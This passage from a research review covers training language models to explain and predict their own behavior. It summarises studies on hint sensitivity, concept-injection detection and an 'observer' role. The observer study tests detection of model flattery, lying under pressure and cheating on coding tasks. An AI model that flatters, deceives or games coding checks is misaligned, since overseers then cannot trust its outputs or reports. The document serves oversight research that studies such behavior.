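Researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers. They then trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. The loss was the next-token loss on the correct explanation, plus a penalty for changing the model's ordinary answers. The answers still drifted somewhat, so some of the original explanations became false. In those cases, the trained model's explanation matched its new behavior 79% of the time, compared with 82% in a similar task about moral judgments and 63% in one about refusing requests. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behavior better than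 the new.

The researchers also trained Qwen to answer nonsense questions without giving it explanations of the answers. It still explained 90.5% of the answers correctly, which suggests that it was not repeating a fixed description of itself.

To see how answers and explanations are connected, Guo and colleagues copied activations from one question to another. Copies that changed Qwen's answer tended to change its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the version trained without the penalty. The explanation seems to reuse the computation that produces the answer, perhaps because this is an easy way to fit the training examples.

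This was supervised fine-tuning, the method that failed for OLMo. The task was different, and this time most of the explanations in the training text were true of the model being trained. When the researchers varied the share of correct labels, Qwen's explanations followed its behavior if at least 70% were correct, but not if 60% or fewer were.

Targeted examples can also improve the detection of injected concepts. Macar and colleagues trained one extra vector in Gemma on sentences that correctly stated whether a concept had been injected. This raised the detection rate for 100 new concepts by 74.7 points without adding false detections. They also cite Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect up to 95.5% of new injected concepts. Next-token training can evidently make a model's reports depend on its activations if the training text describes those activations correctly, which pretraining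 text almost never does.

### A general ability or a trick for one task

Guo and colleagues trained each model on only one narrow task, so their results do not pass Perez and Long's test of held-out categories. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used far more varied examples. They looked for surprising behavior in thousands of real conversations and edited the prompts to find the causes. For instance, Gemma said in 26 of 30 attempts that a piece of code produced numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the code's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

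Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict whether such an edit would change their behavior. Both generalized, improving on new conversations from a different source and on questions with hints, which the training had not included. But they showed no sign of privileged access. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's behavior, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Models trained to explain their behavior in their own words gave explanations that helped weak models predict what the trained model would do, but misled strong ones.

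Other studies did find an advantage for the model itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what their internal features represent and which activations or inputs affect their answers. Models generally explained themselves better than other models could explain them. They also had this advantage on questions with hints, where Binder and colleagues had found none, and nobody has yet explained the disagreement.

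The strongest evidence for a broader ability comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). The researchers added a new role, the "observer", to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant but has its own place in the conversation, where it answers questions about the assistant in the third person. They trained it to predict what the assistant would do and to explain responses shaped by an instruction the observer could not see, such as "talk like a pirate". They then tested it on quite different problems, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks.

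The researchers measured how often the observer rated a case of bad behavior as more suspicious than an innocent one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the observer averaged 0.907. Asking the assistant directly gave 0.776. Two larger models trained on the same examples scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged access. But another outside model with no such training scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts. The two larger models may have learned the task badly, so 0.828 is a better baseline, and the observer's advantage over it is much smaller.

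Giving the role a separate voice helped. When the researchers trained the assistant to answer the same questions in the first person, it scored 0.877. Training the observer also improved the assistant's own direct answers, from 0.776 to 0.892, though the assistant's behavior may also have become easier to judge.

The researchers ask whether the observer introspects or has only learned a good model of the assistant's behavior. All of its training answers came from visible behavior, so either is possible. To find out, they suggest changing the assistant's internal states directly and checking whether the observer reports the change.

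Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested generalization across models instead of questions in *Introspection Adapters*. They fine-tuned many copies of a model to behave in different ways, then trained one small set of extra weights that made all of them describe what they had learned. The same weights also worked on models fine-tuned in other ways. A model's weights can therefore hold information about its habits that it does not normally put into words. But a model that can describe its lasting habits may not be able to report what it is computing at a given moment.

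A more general ability might need a more general training objective. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li, who also led the 2025 study of models explaining their own computations, suggests looking for a training task that needs few resources and would do for introspection what next-token prediction did for language. Predicting one's own next token is one candidate, since it is easy for the model and hard for an outsider. But the training questions would have to be chosen carefully. Anyone can guess that "Paris" affects the continuation of "Paris is the capital of" more than "the" does, so a model could answer many such questions correctly without examining itself.
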